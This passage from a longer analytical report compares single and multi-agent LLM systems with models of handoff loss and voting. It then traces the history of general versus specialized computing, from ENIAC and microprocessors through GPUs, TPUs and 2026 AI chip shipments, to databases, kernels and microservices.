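Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. It starts with c₀ tokens of instructions, and each transaction adds *k* more, so at step *t* it has c₀ + kt tokens in its context. Let the loss g(c) be the negative logarithm of the probability that a step succeeds with *c* tokens in context. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding losses, so the probability that all *L* steps succeed is *e* to the power of minus the total loss.

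The simplest assumption is that the loss grows in a straight line, g(c) = g₀ + λc. Now suppose that a fresh agent takes over after every transaction. It sees the instructions, a summary of *s* tokens and one new transaction, and each handoff costs an additional loss *h* because the summary may leave something out. At step *t*, the single agent loses λ(k(t − 1) − s) more than the fresh agent because of its longer context. Adding this up from step 2 to step *L* and subtracting the *L* − 1 handoffs gives the advantage of division:

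D(L) = (L − 1) × (λkL/2 − λs − h)

Division therefore pays when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

The single agent's extra loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length, while handoff losses grow only in proportion to it, so a divided system does better on a long enough task. But if context length has no effect on accuracy, λ is zero and the advantage of division is −(L − 1)h, so a single agent never does worse. Tran and Kiela reach this conclusion under their assumption of perfect context use.

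For the ledger, Anchan and Sen choose plausible values: 1,000 tokens of instructions, 400 per transaction, summaries of 300, g₀ = 0.002, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The threshold is 21.5, so division pays from 22 steps. Changing agents after every step is wasteful, though. Each agent should handle about √(2h/λk) steps on a long task, which is 4.5 here. The model gives these success rates:

| Steps in the task | One agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
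|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

With a new agent every five steps, division helps from as few as 8 steps. Even for one task and one model, the length at which division starts to help therefore depends on how well someone has chosen the size of the pieces. When Anchan and Sen measured the losses for a small open-weight model, division did better at all three lengths they tried, as predicted, but all three were well above the length at which it was predicted to start helping.

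The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. Real failures tend to cluster on difficult ledgers, so the formula somewhat underestimates the single agent's performance. The model also doesn't require a second agent. One agent that periodically replaces its history with a summary incurs the same handoff penalty and gets the same fresh context, much as Hora builds watches in stages by himself.

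The information lost in a handoff depends on whether the next agent can consult the original records. In an example from Ao and colleagues, a service centre has twelve appointments but capacity for only eleven, so it needs one outside provider. An agent who has read an appointment's record could report, with a single yes or no, whether one named provider is available for it or whether any provider is. With a "yes" to the first, the coordinator can complete the plan immediately. With a "yes" to the second, the coordinator doesn't yet know whom to book, but knows which record to open. Which report is better depends on how hard it is to go back to the record.

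On extremely long tasks, handoffs have to be almost perfect. The probability of success cannot exceed *e* to the power of −(L − 1)h, so a task of a million steps needs an *h* of around one in a million. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues that solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. At each step, it passed on the exact position of every disk, so no information was lost in a summary. A complete record of this kind would be longer for most office jobs.

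### The proof that deeper tasks favour teams

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reach a more optimistic result. In their model, a task has *d* steps in sequence (its depth), and each step needs *w* different skills (its width). If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability *q*, it completes a step with probability s = qʷ and the whole task with probability sᵈ. A team puts *N* agents on every step, and a selector picks the right answer with probability *r* if at least one agent has it. The ratio of the team's success rate to the single agent's is then

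( r[1 − (1 − s)ᴺ] / s )ᵈ

Tang and colleagues prove that the team's relative gain grows without limit as depth increases but levels off at (rN)ᵈ − 1 as width increases.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that the fraction inside the outer brackets is greater than one, meaning that the team already beats the single agent at each step. Any number above one grows without limit when raised to higher powers. Suppose that s = 0.9, there are three agents, and the selector is right 95% of the time. The team is then 1.7 times as likely as the single agent to succeed at 10 steps and about 200 times as likely at 100, where it still fails more than 99% of the time. If the selector is right only 90% of the time, the fraction is just below one, and the team falls further behind the single agent as the task gets deeper.

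Anchan and Sen argue that Tang and colleagues' theorem is about repeating work rather than dividing it. The theorem assumes that all the agents attempt the same step, that they make errors independently, and that extra calls are free. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes, which voting cannot correct. In Anchan and Sen's simplest version, if each copy fails 5.5% of the time and the correlation between failures is 0.12, even an unlimited number of votes leaves a failure rate of about 0.7%. At equal cost, a large vote beats one agent that thinks for longer only if that agent would fail more often than this.

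### How fast accuracy falls

He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Anchan and Sen with a model of research teams. Agents at the bottom of a tree discover *N* findings and send them up through one or more levels of summaries. An agent that receives *b* findings keeps each one with probability Cb^(−δ), where *C* is at most 1. One agent that reads everything keeps C × N^(1−δ) findings. In a tree with *k* levels, each agent reads only N^(1/k) findings, but every finding has to survive *k* summaries. The total that reaches the top is

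Cᵏ × N^(1−δ)

The benefit of smaller batches cancels out exactly, and each extra level multiplies the total by *C*, which He estimates at 0.57 from records of real research agents. Division does protect the top agent. With 10,000 findings and two levels, that agent reads 100 items instead of 10,000, so fewer errors enter the one context that lasts until the end.

The two models disagree because they assume different rates of decline. In He's model, the loss from crowding grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so handling 10,000 items at once is only twice as harmful as handling 100, and splitting them into two levels of 100 does just as much harm. In the ledger model, the loss grows in direct proportion to the length of the context, so 10,000 tokens are a hundred times as harmful as 100. The tasks also differ, since a research report can still be useful after losing a third of its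 sources, while one wrong entry makes a ledger's final balance wrong. Even in He's model, a tree of small batches delivers more if agents can summarize small batches almost perfectly and lose much more from large ones.

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a handoff helps when the amount of context it removes exceeds β times the relevant information it loses. The paper assumes that β is larger for stronger models, because clutter harms their performance less and missing information therefore matters relatively more. Under this assumption, division will matter less as models improve. The paper's experiments broadly fit this pattern, but its theory does not derive the rise in β.

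In the ledger model, halving the rate at which an AI model loses accuracy as its context grows raises the threshold for handing off after every step from 22 steps to 42. If its summaries also lose half as much, the threshold returns to 22. So better AI models reduce the need for division only if they get better at handling long contexts faster than they get better at handoffs. Even then, customers may start giving them longer jobs, and if the typical job grows from 20 steps to 200, a threshold of 42 still favours division.

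## Case histories: general and special-purpose processors

Engineers have had to choose between general and special-purpose processors since the 1940s, so computing provides a long record for checking the economic models.

### From ENIAC to the microprocessor

The US Army paid about $500,000 for ENIAC, a machine with some 18,000 vacuum tubes that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania unveiled in 1946. ENIAC could in principle do any calculation, but Thompson and Spanuth classify it as special-purpose because it mainly computed artillery range tables and its operators had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different job. It could compute a trajectory in about 30 seconds, compared with 20 hours for a person with a desk calculator.

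The stored program ended this way of working. A stored-program computer keeps instructions in memory along with data, so users change the task by loading new instructions. A machine in Manchester ran the first such program in 1948, and in the same year the Army's staff rearranged ENIAC to read instructions from banks of switches. This made ENIAC about six times slower but cut the setup time for a new problem from days to hours. The Army could accept the loss of speed because punched cards couldn't feed ENIAC fast enough to use its full speed, and because scientists kept bringing new kinds of problems after the war. General machines were still no faster than the specialized ENIAC, which lasted about two years, but the work had become more varied and flexibility now mattered more than speed.

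The makers of electronic calculators faced a similar choice in the late 1960s. A custom chip held only the circuits that one calculator needed, so it was small, and small chips were cheap because fewer of them had defects. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a set of twelve custom chips for a printing calculator. Intel's engineers proposed four chips instead, one of them a small general processor that would run a calculator program stored on another chip. Busicom gave up its exclusive rights in return for lower prices, and in November 1971 Intel began selling the processor as the 4004, the first commercial microprocessor.

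Microprocessors then displaced custom chips in many products. *Implications of Makimoto's Wave* (Makimoto, 2013), by a veteran of Hitachi's chip business, attributes this to design costs. Each microprocessor cost more than a custom chip because it included circuits that a given product didn't use, but the manufacturer avoided the expense and delay of designing a chip. That suited products with low sales or short lives. The switch took several years, and microprocessor sales began to grow rapidly around 1977.

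Cheap calculators used dedicated chips instead. In 1971 Busicom also sold a pocket calculator built around a single dedicated chip from another supplier, Mostek, and mass-market calculators followed that example. Millions of identical calculators could share one design cost, which meets the volume condition in Thompson and Spanuth's formula. The 4004 was developed for a calculator, but it did best in products that sold too few units to cover the cost of designing a custom chip.

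### Lisp machines and vector supercomputers

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp. A variable in Lisp can hold a whole number at one moment and a list of words the next, so a program has to check that two values are both numbers before adding them. An ordinary processor needed extra instructions for each check. Lisp machines, designed by researchers at MIT and sold by Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. from about 1980, stored a few extra bits with every value to mark its type. Special circuits checked those bits while the addition was under way. The machines also had hardware that helped clear memory a program no longer needed.

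Workstations from companies such as Sun displaced Lisp machines within about a decade, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987. The workstations used mass-produced microprocessors, which improved quickly because so many other customers were paying for them, and better compilers removed many type checks before the program ran. Lisp machines sold in much smaller numbers, perhaps 7,000 by 1988. That is less than a tenth of the 83,000 that the break-even formula requires even for a hundredfold speed-up when general-purpose processors are improving fastest. The formula's cost assumptions come from a later period, but Lisp machines never had close to a hundredfold advantage.

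It's hard to say how much better workstations contributed to the collapse of Lisp machines, because demand for Lisp fell at the same time. Companies that had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, were starting to lose interest in them. Lisp machines might have failed in 1987 even without competition from general-purpose computers.

General-purpose microprocessors took longer to displace vector supercomputers. The Cray-1 of 1976 could apply one instruction to as many as 64 numbers in quick succession, which suited problems such as weather forecasting, where the same formula applies at every point on a grid. Such machines cost millions of dollars each, and from the late 1980s researchers began to connect large numbers of cheap microprocessors instead. In 1993 vector machines made up about two-thirds of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers,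 and ten years later they made up less than a tenth. By 1997 the fastest machine on the list, ASCI Red, contained more than 9,000 Pentium Pro processors, which Intel also sold for ordinary computers.

Microprocessors had come to offer much of a vector processor's speed at a tiny fraction of the price, and programmers had learned to divide a simulation among thousands of chips that exchange messages. As a result, compound systems of general parts displaced the single specialized processor. Specialized machines still performed best on some work. Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine for climate research, led the TOP500 list of supercomputers from 2002 to 2004 and was about five times as fast as the runner-up at its launch, but it had little effect on what other laboratories bought.

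### GPUs, Bitcoin chips and TPUs

General processors lost their main advantage around 2005. Until then, each time transistors shrank, engineers could run chips faster without using more power, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. When that stopped, as Thompson and Spanuth describe, engineers could no longer rely on faster clock speeds to improve CPUs.

The graphics processing unit, or GPU, was the first specialized processor to benefit on a large scale. Nvidia sold its early GPUs to video game players. According to Thompson and Spanuth, a GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but does around 100 times as many calculations per tick, and it often moves 5 to 10 times as much data to and from memory. But it waits at least six times as many ticks for any particular piece of data, so it works well only when a program's data needs are predictable.

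Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make work suitable for specialized hardware: many calculations can run in parallel, they follow a regular pattern, they need few trips to memory, and they tolerate low precision. Neural networks fit this description almost perfectly. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on two gaming GPUs, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Nvidia, which sells GPUs, estimated in 2017 that a GPU trained AlexNet at least 35 times as fast as a CPU. In 2018, for the first time, the supercomputers newly added to the TOP500 got more of their performance from specialized processors than from general-purpose ones. General-purpose chips had displaced vector machines over roughly a decade, and GPUs reversed much of that shift about 15 years later.

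By the time researchers trained AlexNet on GPUs, though, the GPU had become much less specialized. Nvidia's 1999 chips put every image through a fixed series of steps. From 2001 programmers could replace some of those steps with their own short programs, and in 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for running ordinary scientific calculations on a GPU. The AlexNet researchers needed that flexibility because the chips hadn't been designed for their work. Loukides (2022) points out in *The General Purpose Pendulum* that GPUs are also much less specialized than the older vector processors. So this specialized chip displaced the CPU in AI only after it had become general enough to do work its designers hadn't planned for.

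Bitcoin mining shows how quickly specialized chips can displace GPUs. Miners compete to find a number for which a fixed formula, SHA-256, gives a sufficiently small result, and they can only do this by trying enormous quantities of numbers. They began with CPUs in 2009, moved to GPUs the next year, and from early 2013 bought machines with chips that compute only SHA-256. The first such machines made roughly 100 times as many guesses per second as a good graphics card, and miners stopped using GPUs for Bitcoin within a year or so. Specialized chips were worth developing because Bitcoin's rising price had made the market big enough to pay for their design, and the formula was not going to change.

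The formula for another currency, Monero, did change. In 2018, soon after the manufacturer Bitmain announced a machine for mining Monero, the currency's developers altered the formula, which made the machine useless for that purpose. The following year they adopted a formula that runs best on ordinary CPUs. Bitmain had specialized in a task that other people controlled, so its machine could become useless without any mistake by its engineers.

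Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, falls between a general-purpose and a special-purpose processor. Google engineers estimated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its data centres. Google had its own chip running by 2015. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported in 2017 that it ran trained neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its time. Most of that speed came from a grid of 65,536 small multipliers, because neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Google added the ability to train networks in the second version. The company had specialized in arithmetic that many models share, so later TPUs could run transformers, a design that researchers only introduced in 2017.

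### The wheel of reincarnation

In a 1968 paper about hardware for drawing on computer screens, Theodore Myer and Ivan Sutherland described a version of this back-and-forth, which they called the wheel of reincarnation. At first, the main computer calculated the position of each point and sent it to the screen. This used up the computer's time, so engineers added a separate display processor that could fetch a list of points by itself. They then gave it commands for drawing lines and characters, and later for repeating a command or jumping to another part of the list. Myer and Sutherland ended up with what amounted to a full computer with some graphics features. It was so busy with general duties that they wanted to add a second, simpler processor to do the drawing, and that one began to gain features too.

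GPUs have gone through the cycle from specialized to general and back at least once. They started as specialized hardware, became programmable, and ended up as general parallel computers. In 2017, Nvidia began adding specialized circuits for matrix multiplication to them. Functions can also move from a separate chip back into the main processor. In 1980, Intel sold a separate chip for floating-point arithmetic, the 8087, and in 1989 it built the same function into its 486 processor.

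The wheel mostly describes where in a machine a function sits, and does little to predict which kind of chip will sell. It also doesn't specify how long a turn takes, so almost any sequence of designs can count as part of one. It works better as a warning to designers, who tend to add one reasonable feature at a time without noticing that they are rebuilding the machine they were trying to relieve.

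### AI chips in late 2026

Nvidia's GPUs, which anyone can buy, now compete with custom AI chips, which companies such as Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centres. Industry analysts often call the custom chips ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits).

Custom chips and GPUs now ship in similar numbers. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that custom chips will overtake GPUs for the first time in 2027, with 15.3 million of 26 million units. It forecasts that Google's shipments will rise by 134% that year and Nvidia's by 18%. Those growth rates imply that custom chips have about 46% of shipments in 2026 and Nvidia about 49%. The research firm Omdia expects custom chips to overtake GPUs in 2028, according to Sina's *Omdia：2028年AI-ASIC出货量超GPU* (2026).

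Other measures favour GPUs. EMSNow reports a forecast that custom designs will account for just over a quarter of AI servers, rather than chips, in 2026. In Epoch AI's data from January 2026, Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's total computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

| Measure | GPUs | Custom chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped, 2026 (DIGITIMES, from growth rates) | 54%, of which Nvidia 49% | 46%, of which Google 22% |
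| Chips shipped, 2027 (DIGITIMES forecast) | 41%, of which Nvidia 35% | 59%, of which Google 31% |
| Chips shipped, 2028 (Omdia forecast, from Sina) | 49% | 51% |
| AI servers shipped, 2026 (forecast, from EMSNow) | 69.7% | 27.8% |
| Total computing capacity, January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Nvidia over 60% | Much of the rest |

The forecasts differ on the number of custom chips as well as the date. DIGITIMES expects 15.3 million in 2027, while Omdia expects only 10.5 million in 2028, so the two firms are probably counting different sets of products. Omdia also expects GPUs to bring in more revenue than custom chips until 2032, because GPUs are expensive and their prices are still rising.

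Because some chips are far more powerful than others, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on each chip's peak number of low-precision operations per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion relies on specifications on paper, and most of Epoch's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, Google owned more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

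All of this growth depends on a few very large buyers. The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips* reports that six customers accounted for most of a 221% rise in Broadcom's AI chip revenue, and that the financing of its biggest deals is unclear. Asia Times reports that the AI model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu all moved towards their own chips within a few weeks of each other. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive as saying that shipments for OpenAI and Meta are increasing. Yet Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training into inference, the work that should suit custom chips best.

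Custom chips of this kind are still fairly flexible. Broadcom also delivers TPUs for Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. A few start-ups have specialized much further. In 2024 Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers. In February 2026 Taalas announced one with a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, wired permanently into its circuits. Taalas put its speed at about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, far faster than a GPU, and said it could turn a new model into a chip within two months.

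The disadvantage is the model's age, since Meta had released it 19 months earlier. At Roodman's estimated rate, the price of a given level of performance falls nearly 60-fold in that time. A chip with one model built in therefore needs either a huge cost advantage or a job that an old model can do well enough for years. When Intel still dominated inference, an analyst named Freund made a milder form of this objection, telling EEJournal that he thought custom chips would struggle to keep up with changing neural networks and that AI in data centres "demands programmability". TPUs have so far avoided this problem because they are programmable. The Taalas chip is about as specialized as a processor can be, but the model on it is a general one that can translate, summarize and write code, so the chip's success would not be evidence for specialized models.

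### Makimoto's wave

Makimoto thinks the chip industry alternates between standard and custom chips, changing direction about every ten years. In *Makimoto's Wave*, he recalls getting the idea in 1987, after Hitachi had demoted him to a smaller factory and he had time to wonder why the chip market fluctuated so violently. The magazine *Electronics Weekly* named the pattern after him in 1991.

He explains the shifts as a pendulum swinging between custom and standard chips. Custom chips give customers higher performance, lower power use and a product that differs from their competitors'. Standard chips cost less at the outset, reach the market sooner and adapt more easily. When the industry has moved far toward one kind, customers miss the advantages of the other. New technology also moves the pendulum. Better design software makes custom chips easier to produce, while an invention like the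 microprocessor favors standard ones.

| Period | Makimoto's label | Leading products | When he applied the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–67 | Standard | Transistors | Afterwards |
| 1967–77 | Custom | Calculator chips | Afterwards |
| 1977–87 | Standard | Microprocessors, memory | Afterwards |
| 1987–97 | Custom | Application-specific chips | In 1987, with the trend already visible |
| 1997–2007 | Standard | Field-programmable chips | In 1987 |
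| 2007–17 | Custom | Phone and tablet chips | By 2013 |
| 2017–27 | Standard | "Highly Flexible Super Integration" | By 2013 |

Only two of the seven periods, 1997–2007 and 2017–27, give a real test, because they are the only ones Makimoto predicted years in advance. For the first, he predicted the rise of field-programmable chips, whose circuits customers can rearrange after buying them. Sales did grow. In *The Hot Decade of Field Programmable Technologies*, Makimoto supports the forecast by noting that one type, the FPGA, had overtaken gate arrays, an older kind of semi-custom chip, but that is weak evidence that field-programmable chips defined the decade. Semiconductor Engineering's *Makimoto’s Wave* objects that FPGAs never became mainstream, and reports that many people consider the last few swings unconvincing. On that view, the industry has stayed in a standard era since the microprocessor,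 because even a custom phone chip consists mostly of general-purpose processor designs.

Makimoto predicted that between 2017 and 2027 chips would become too complex for most customers to design, so they would buy flexible chips that combined a processor, programmable circuits and other units. He cited a plan by the FPGA maker Altera as an example. Taken literally, the forecast has failed. FPGAs didn't become the main processors for AI, and Intel, which had paid $16.7 billion for Altera in 2015, sold a majority stake in 2025 in a deal that valued the company at $8.75 billion.

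Makimoto's prediction partly holds on a looser reading, in which "standard" means a chip that anyone can buy and "custom" means one designed for a particular company. Nvidia's GPUs are then standard, and they led the market for most of the decade, as he would have expected. But custom AI chips went from almost nothing to nearly half of shipments, contrary to his prediction. He was right that design costs would put custom chips out of reach for most companies, since so few customers account for Broadcom's sales. He didn't foresee that a single company would want so many chips a year that even a very expensive design would cost little per chip. DIGITIMES forecasts that Google will want eight million in 2027.

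Whether the forecast holds depends on how GPUs are classified, since the shipments are the same either way. If "custom" means "specialized compared with a CPU", GPUs also count as custom, and the forecast fails for the whole decade. A defender of the forecast can instead call the GPU a highly flexible, highly integrated chip, which is accurate, and can even claim the crossover in 2027 or 2028 as the next turn of the wave, on schedule.

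Makimoto describes FPGAs as "standardized in manufacturing but customized in application", so they could have led either a standard or a custom decade. His evidence for the custom decade after 2007 includes the growth of Qualcomm, whose products he classifies as "application specific standard products". In the memoir, most of which first appeared between 2006 and 2008, he wrote that the cycle would no longer be simple and that standardization and customization would coexist, but in 2013 he extended the regular ten-year pattern to 2027.

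Loukides finds one swing in the same industry where Makimoto finds seven. He describes a trend towards general machines that lasted some 70 years and may now be reversing, as companies design chips, software and neural networks together. Since two informed observers disagree this much about the number of turning points, the dates of past turns are a poor guide to the next one. The forces behind the swings are more useful, because we can predict from them that companies will choose custom chips when design gets cheaper or their own orders get bigger. Anyone can check that prediction without deciding whether the decade is general or specialized.

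### Missing cases and connected ones

Specialized processors look more successful than they have been, because many that failed left little record. Histories of computing mostly cover machines that people remember, and shipment figures omit start-ups that ran out of money before finishing a chip. The EEJournal article that quoted Freund named three makers of AI accelerators that Intel had bought, and Freund remarked that many other companies still had no working chips. Intel abandoned the chips of one of the three, Nervana, in 2020, and that failure is on record because Intel is famous.

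Failed general designs are also missing from the record. Intel spent years on Larrabee, a graphics chip made of many small general-purpose cores, but in 2009 it cancelled the version it had planned to sell to consumers. If Larrabee had worked, the GPU might have marked a turn toward general-purpose hardware instead. We don't know whether failed general designs or failed specialized ones are more common, so we can't correct for the missing cases simply by lowering our estimate of how well specialized designs do.

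The recorded successes also influenced one another. Lisp machines and vector supercomputers both lost to the same cheap microprocessors, whose development buyers of personal computers had largely paid for. Later, video-game players paid for the development of GPUs, which Bitcoin miners and AI researchers then put to other uses. The progress of neural networks on GPUs gave Google a reason to build TPUs. These cases therefore amount to roughly one win for general processors before CPU progress slowed around 2005 and one for specialized processors afterward, rather than two and three independent wins.

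## Case histories: software, devices and machines

Cheap microprocessors also ended the dedicated word processor, which had far more users than Lisp machines did. In the late 1970s, offices that wanted to edit text on a screen bought computers that did little else. Wang Laboratories led the market, and from 1980 IBM sold a rival, the Displaywriter, for about $7,900. Personal computers were clumsier for typing at first, but they cost less and could also run a spreadsheet. Connecticut Mutual, an insurer that used Wang machines, paid for MultiMate, a program that copied Wang's commands on an IBM PC. Wang filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992.

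Dedicated word processors lost to PCs because the two shared nearly all their components. Both had a microprocessor, memory, a screen, a keyboard and disk drives. The Wang's specialization was mostly in its software and key labels, and a PC owner could buy similar software for a few hundred dollars. No dedicated word processor had the hundredfold advantage over a PC that some specialized chips have over a CPU. Writing software stayed specialized even after people moved to general-purpose computers.

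### What smartphones absorbed and what they left

Compact cameras lost to phones even though they had components that phones lacked. The table gives worldwide shipments in millions, as reported by CIPA, the trade body for Japan's camera makers.

| Year | All digital cameras | Built-in lens (mostly compacts) | Interchangeable lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 121.5 | 108.6 | 12.9 |
| 2023 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
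| 2025 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 9.6 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

Statista's *Camera Industry* attributes the collapse in camera shipments mainly to casual photographers, who stopped buying compacts once they had smartphones. From 2010 to 2025, shipments of cameras with built-in lenses fell by 98%, while shipments of interchangeable-lens cameras fell by about 46%. Interchangeable-lens cameras now make up three quarters of the market, up from a tenth. Capture's *The photography resurgence is real* reports that 6.3 million of the 7 million interchangeable-lens cameras shipped were mirrorless models, which have displaced most of the older single-lens reflex cameras.

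Phones replaced most compact cameras because they were more convenient. Early phone cameras took worse pictures than compacts, but their owners were already carrying them and could send a picture to a friend at once. They had bought the phone for other reasons, so the camera cost them almost nothing extra. The surviving cameras use large sensors and long lenses that don't fit in a pocket, so a phone can't easily match them. A full-frame sensor has roughly ten times the area of the main sensor in a good phone, so it collects much more light.

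Compacts have made a small comeback. PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026) reports that manufacturers had to sell from stock in 2025 to meet demand for compacts. According to Digital Camera World (2026), they were one of only two categories that grew in the first half of 2026, when total shipments were almost flat. But the forecast for compact shipments in 2026 is still under 3% of the 2010 figure. A displaced specialized device can evidently keep a small group of enthusiasts, and maybe even win some back, without threatening the product that displaced it.

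Navigation units and music players did little that a smartphone couldn't. When Google announced free turn-by-turn directions for Android phones in October 2009, shares in the navigation companies Garmin and TomTom fell by 16% and 21% in a day. Apple sold about 55 million iPods in its 2008 financial year, but it put the same functions in the iPhone and discontinued the last iPod in 2022. Garmin eventually did well by selling sports watches and aviation and marine equipment to customers who need longer battery life, tougher hardware or certified instruments.

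### Databases and "one size fits all"

A database is a program that stores and retrieves records. Most business databases are relational, which means they keep records in tables that people query in a language called SQL. For about 25 years, each big vendor sold a single relational database for all purposes. In 2005, Stonebraker and Çetintemel's *One Size Fits All* predicted that this market would break up into separate database engines for different jobs.

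Their main evidence came from a task for a mutual fund company, which wanted a warning whenever its share-price feeds ran late. The program had to watch 4,500 securities. A price counted as late after 5 seconds for 500 busy securities and after 60 seconds for the rest. On an ordinary PC, StreamBase's specialized engine handled 160,000 messages a second. StreamBase's engineers could get a popular relational database to handle only 900.

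Stonebraker and Çetintemel were both affiliated with StreamBase, and an engineer from the database's vendor might have done better than 900 messages a second. But tuning seems unlikely to have closed a gap of nearly 180 times, because the causes were in the database's design. The relational database stored each message before examining it, whereas StreamBase examined messages as they arrived. SQL also had no convenient way to query the last few seconds of an endless stream. The database ran as a separate program from the application, so the computer had to keep switching between the two.

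*What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around* (Stonebraker and Pavlo, 2024) reviewed the two decades that followed. Specialized engines had clearly won in data warehouses, where companies analyse their past sales. Older databases store a table row by row, so averaging one column of a hundred-column table means reading all hundred. A column store keeps each column together, so it can read just that one. Every vendor active in that market has switched to column stores.

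Most other challengers to relational databases ended up in a niche or came to resemble the databases they were meant to replace. Google built MapReduce in 2003 to process its copy of the web. Many companies adopted an open-source version, but Google had dropped the system by 2014. In the 2000s, vendors of "NoSQL" databases, which store flexible documents instead of tables, told customers that SQL was too slow. By the end of the 2010s, nearly all of them had added a version of SQL, and relational databases could also store documents.

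Vector databases are the most recent challengers to relational databases. They find the stored texts or images whose meaning is closest to a query, and developers often use them to supply language models with documents. Several relational databases added the same kind of search within a year of ChatGPT's release. Stonebraker and Pavlo call the vector index "a feature, not the foundation of a new system architecture", and point out that most vendors added one simply by integrating an open-source library. In a 2026 talk with the same title as the review, Pavlo still recommends a relational database as the default.

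The outcome in these cases seems to depend on how much separate engineering the specialized product needs. A vector database needs a special index but otherwise shares almost everything with an ordinary database, so general products could add the index quickly. A column store needs its own storage format and way of running queries, which vendors couldn't simply add to an existing row store. Market size also matters. Scientists still use databases built for large grids of measurements, but no major cloud provider offers one as a service, presumably because too few customers would pay. Stonebraker and Pavlo expect custom database hardware to succeed only at the largest cloud companies, which can justify spending $50–100 million on development. Google was likewise large enough to justify the cost of developing its TPUs.

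Stonebraker co-wrote both papers, and they conflict less than their tone suggests. The 2005 paper is about engines, while the 2024 paper is mostly about how people describe and query their data. Column stores are specialized engines, yet analysts query them in SQL. The 2005 paper allowed for this, suggesting that several engines might share one front end. How stream processing fared is less clear, because the 2024 review doesn't treat it as a separate category.

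StreamBase's engine was specialized in scope, but its designers wanted it to be monolithic in structure. A conventional stream-processing application spread its work over a messaging system, a database and an application server, and each message crossed a boundary between programs six times. Stonebraker and Çetintemel found that calling a small storage library was about ten times faster when it ran inside the same program than when it ran as a separate one. They concluded that a stream engine should do all three jobs in a single program on each machine.

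### Kernels

Operating system designers argued about the same overhead of crossing boundaries in the early 1990s. An operating system's *kernel* is the program that controls the hardware for all the others. In a monolithic kernel, the file system, the network code and the drivers for devices such as disks all run inside the kernel. A *microkernel* keeps only a few basic functions, including message passing, and leaves the rest to separate programs. If a printer driver crashes on a microkernel, the rest of the machine can keep running.

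Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam who had written a small teaching system called MINIX, started the best-known argument over kernel design in January 1992, a few months after Linus Torvalds released Linux. In *LINUX is obsolete* (Tanenbaum and Torvalds, 1992), he advised anyone who wanted a modern free system to look for one based on a microkernel, "like maybe GNU". *New light on an old story* (Emde, 2007) recounts that he soon called designing a monolithic kernel in 1991 "a fundamental error". Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, conceded that microkernels were nicer in theory, but argued that Linux was available and the GNU kernel wasn't (reprinted in *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate*, O'Reilly, 1999).

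Linux went on to run most of the world's servers, every Android phone and, since 2017, every supercomputer on the TOP500 list. GNU's microkernel system never came into wide use. Part of the reason was the overhead of coordinating separate programs. To read a file on Linux, a program enters the kernel once and comes back with the data. On a microkernel, it may have to send a message to a file program, which sends another to a disk driver, and the replies come back by the same route. Early microkernels passed messages slowly.

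Better engineering removed most of that overhead. Hermann Härtig and colleagues reported in 1997 that a version of Linux running on L4, a fast microkernel, lost only about 5% of its throughput. The loss was five to seven times as large on Mach, an older microkernel. But by then Linux had thousands of contributors and a growing collection of drivers, and a 5% loss was one more reason not to switch. Coordination overhead therefore better explains how monolithic kernels got ahead than why they stayed ahead.

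Microkernels found markets where a failure would do serious damage or an attack is likely. The microkernel system QNX runs in well over 200 million cars, and Apple uses a relative of the L4 microkernel in the chip that protects an iPhone's encryption keys. Intel put a version of MINIX into a management processor inside its chipsets, so Tanenbaum's system ended up in a very large number of PCs, mostly without their owners' knowledge. The main kernel of Macs and iPhones is a compromise that started from Mach but, for speed, runs the file system and network code in the same protected space as Mach.

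### Microservices and the return to one program

Companies that run large websites often divide their software into *microservices*, small programs that each do one job, such as handling payments, and that developers can update without touching the rest. *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures* (Nuthalapati, 2026) describes how Netflix adopted this approach after a corrupted database stopped it from shipping DVDs for about three days in August 2008. The migration took seven years, and Netflix now runs more than a thousand microservices. Atlassian, which makes project management software, went from about 15 microservices in January 2016 to over 1,300.

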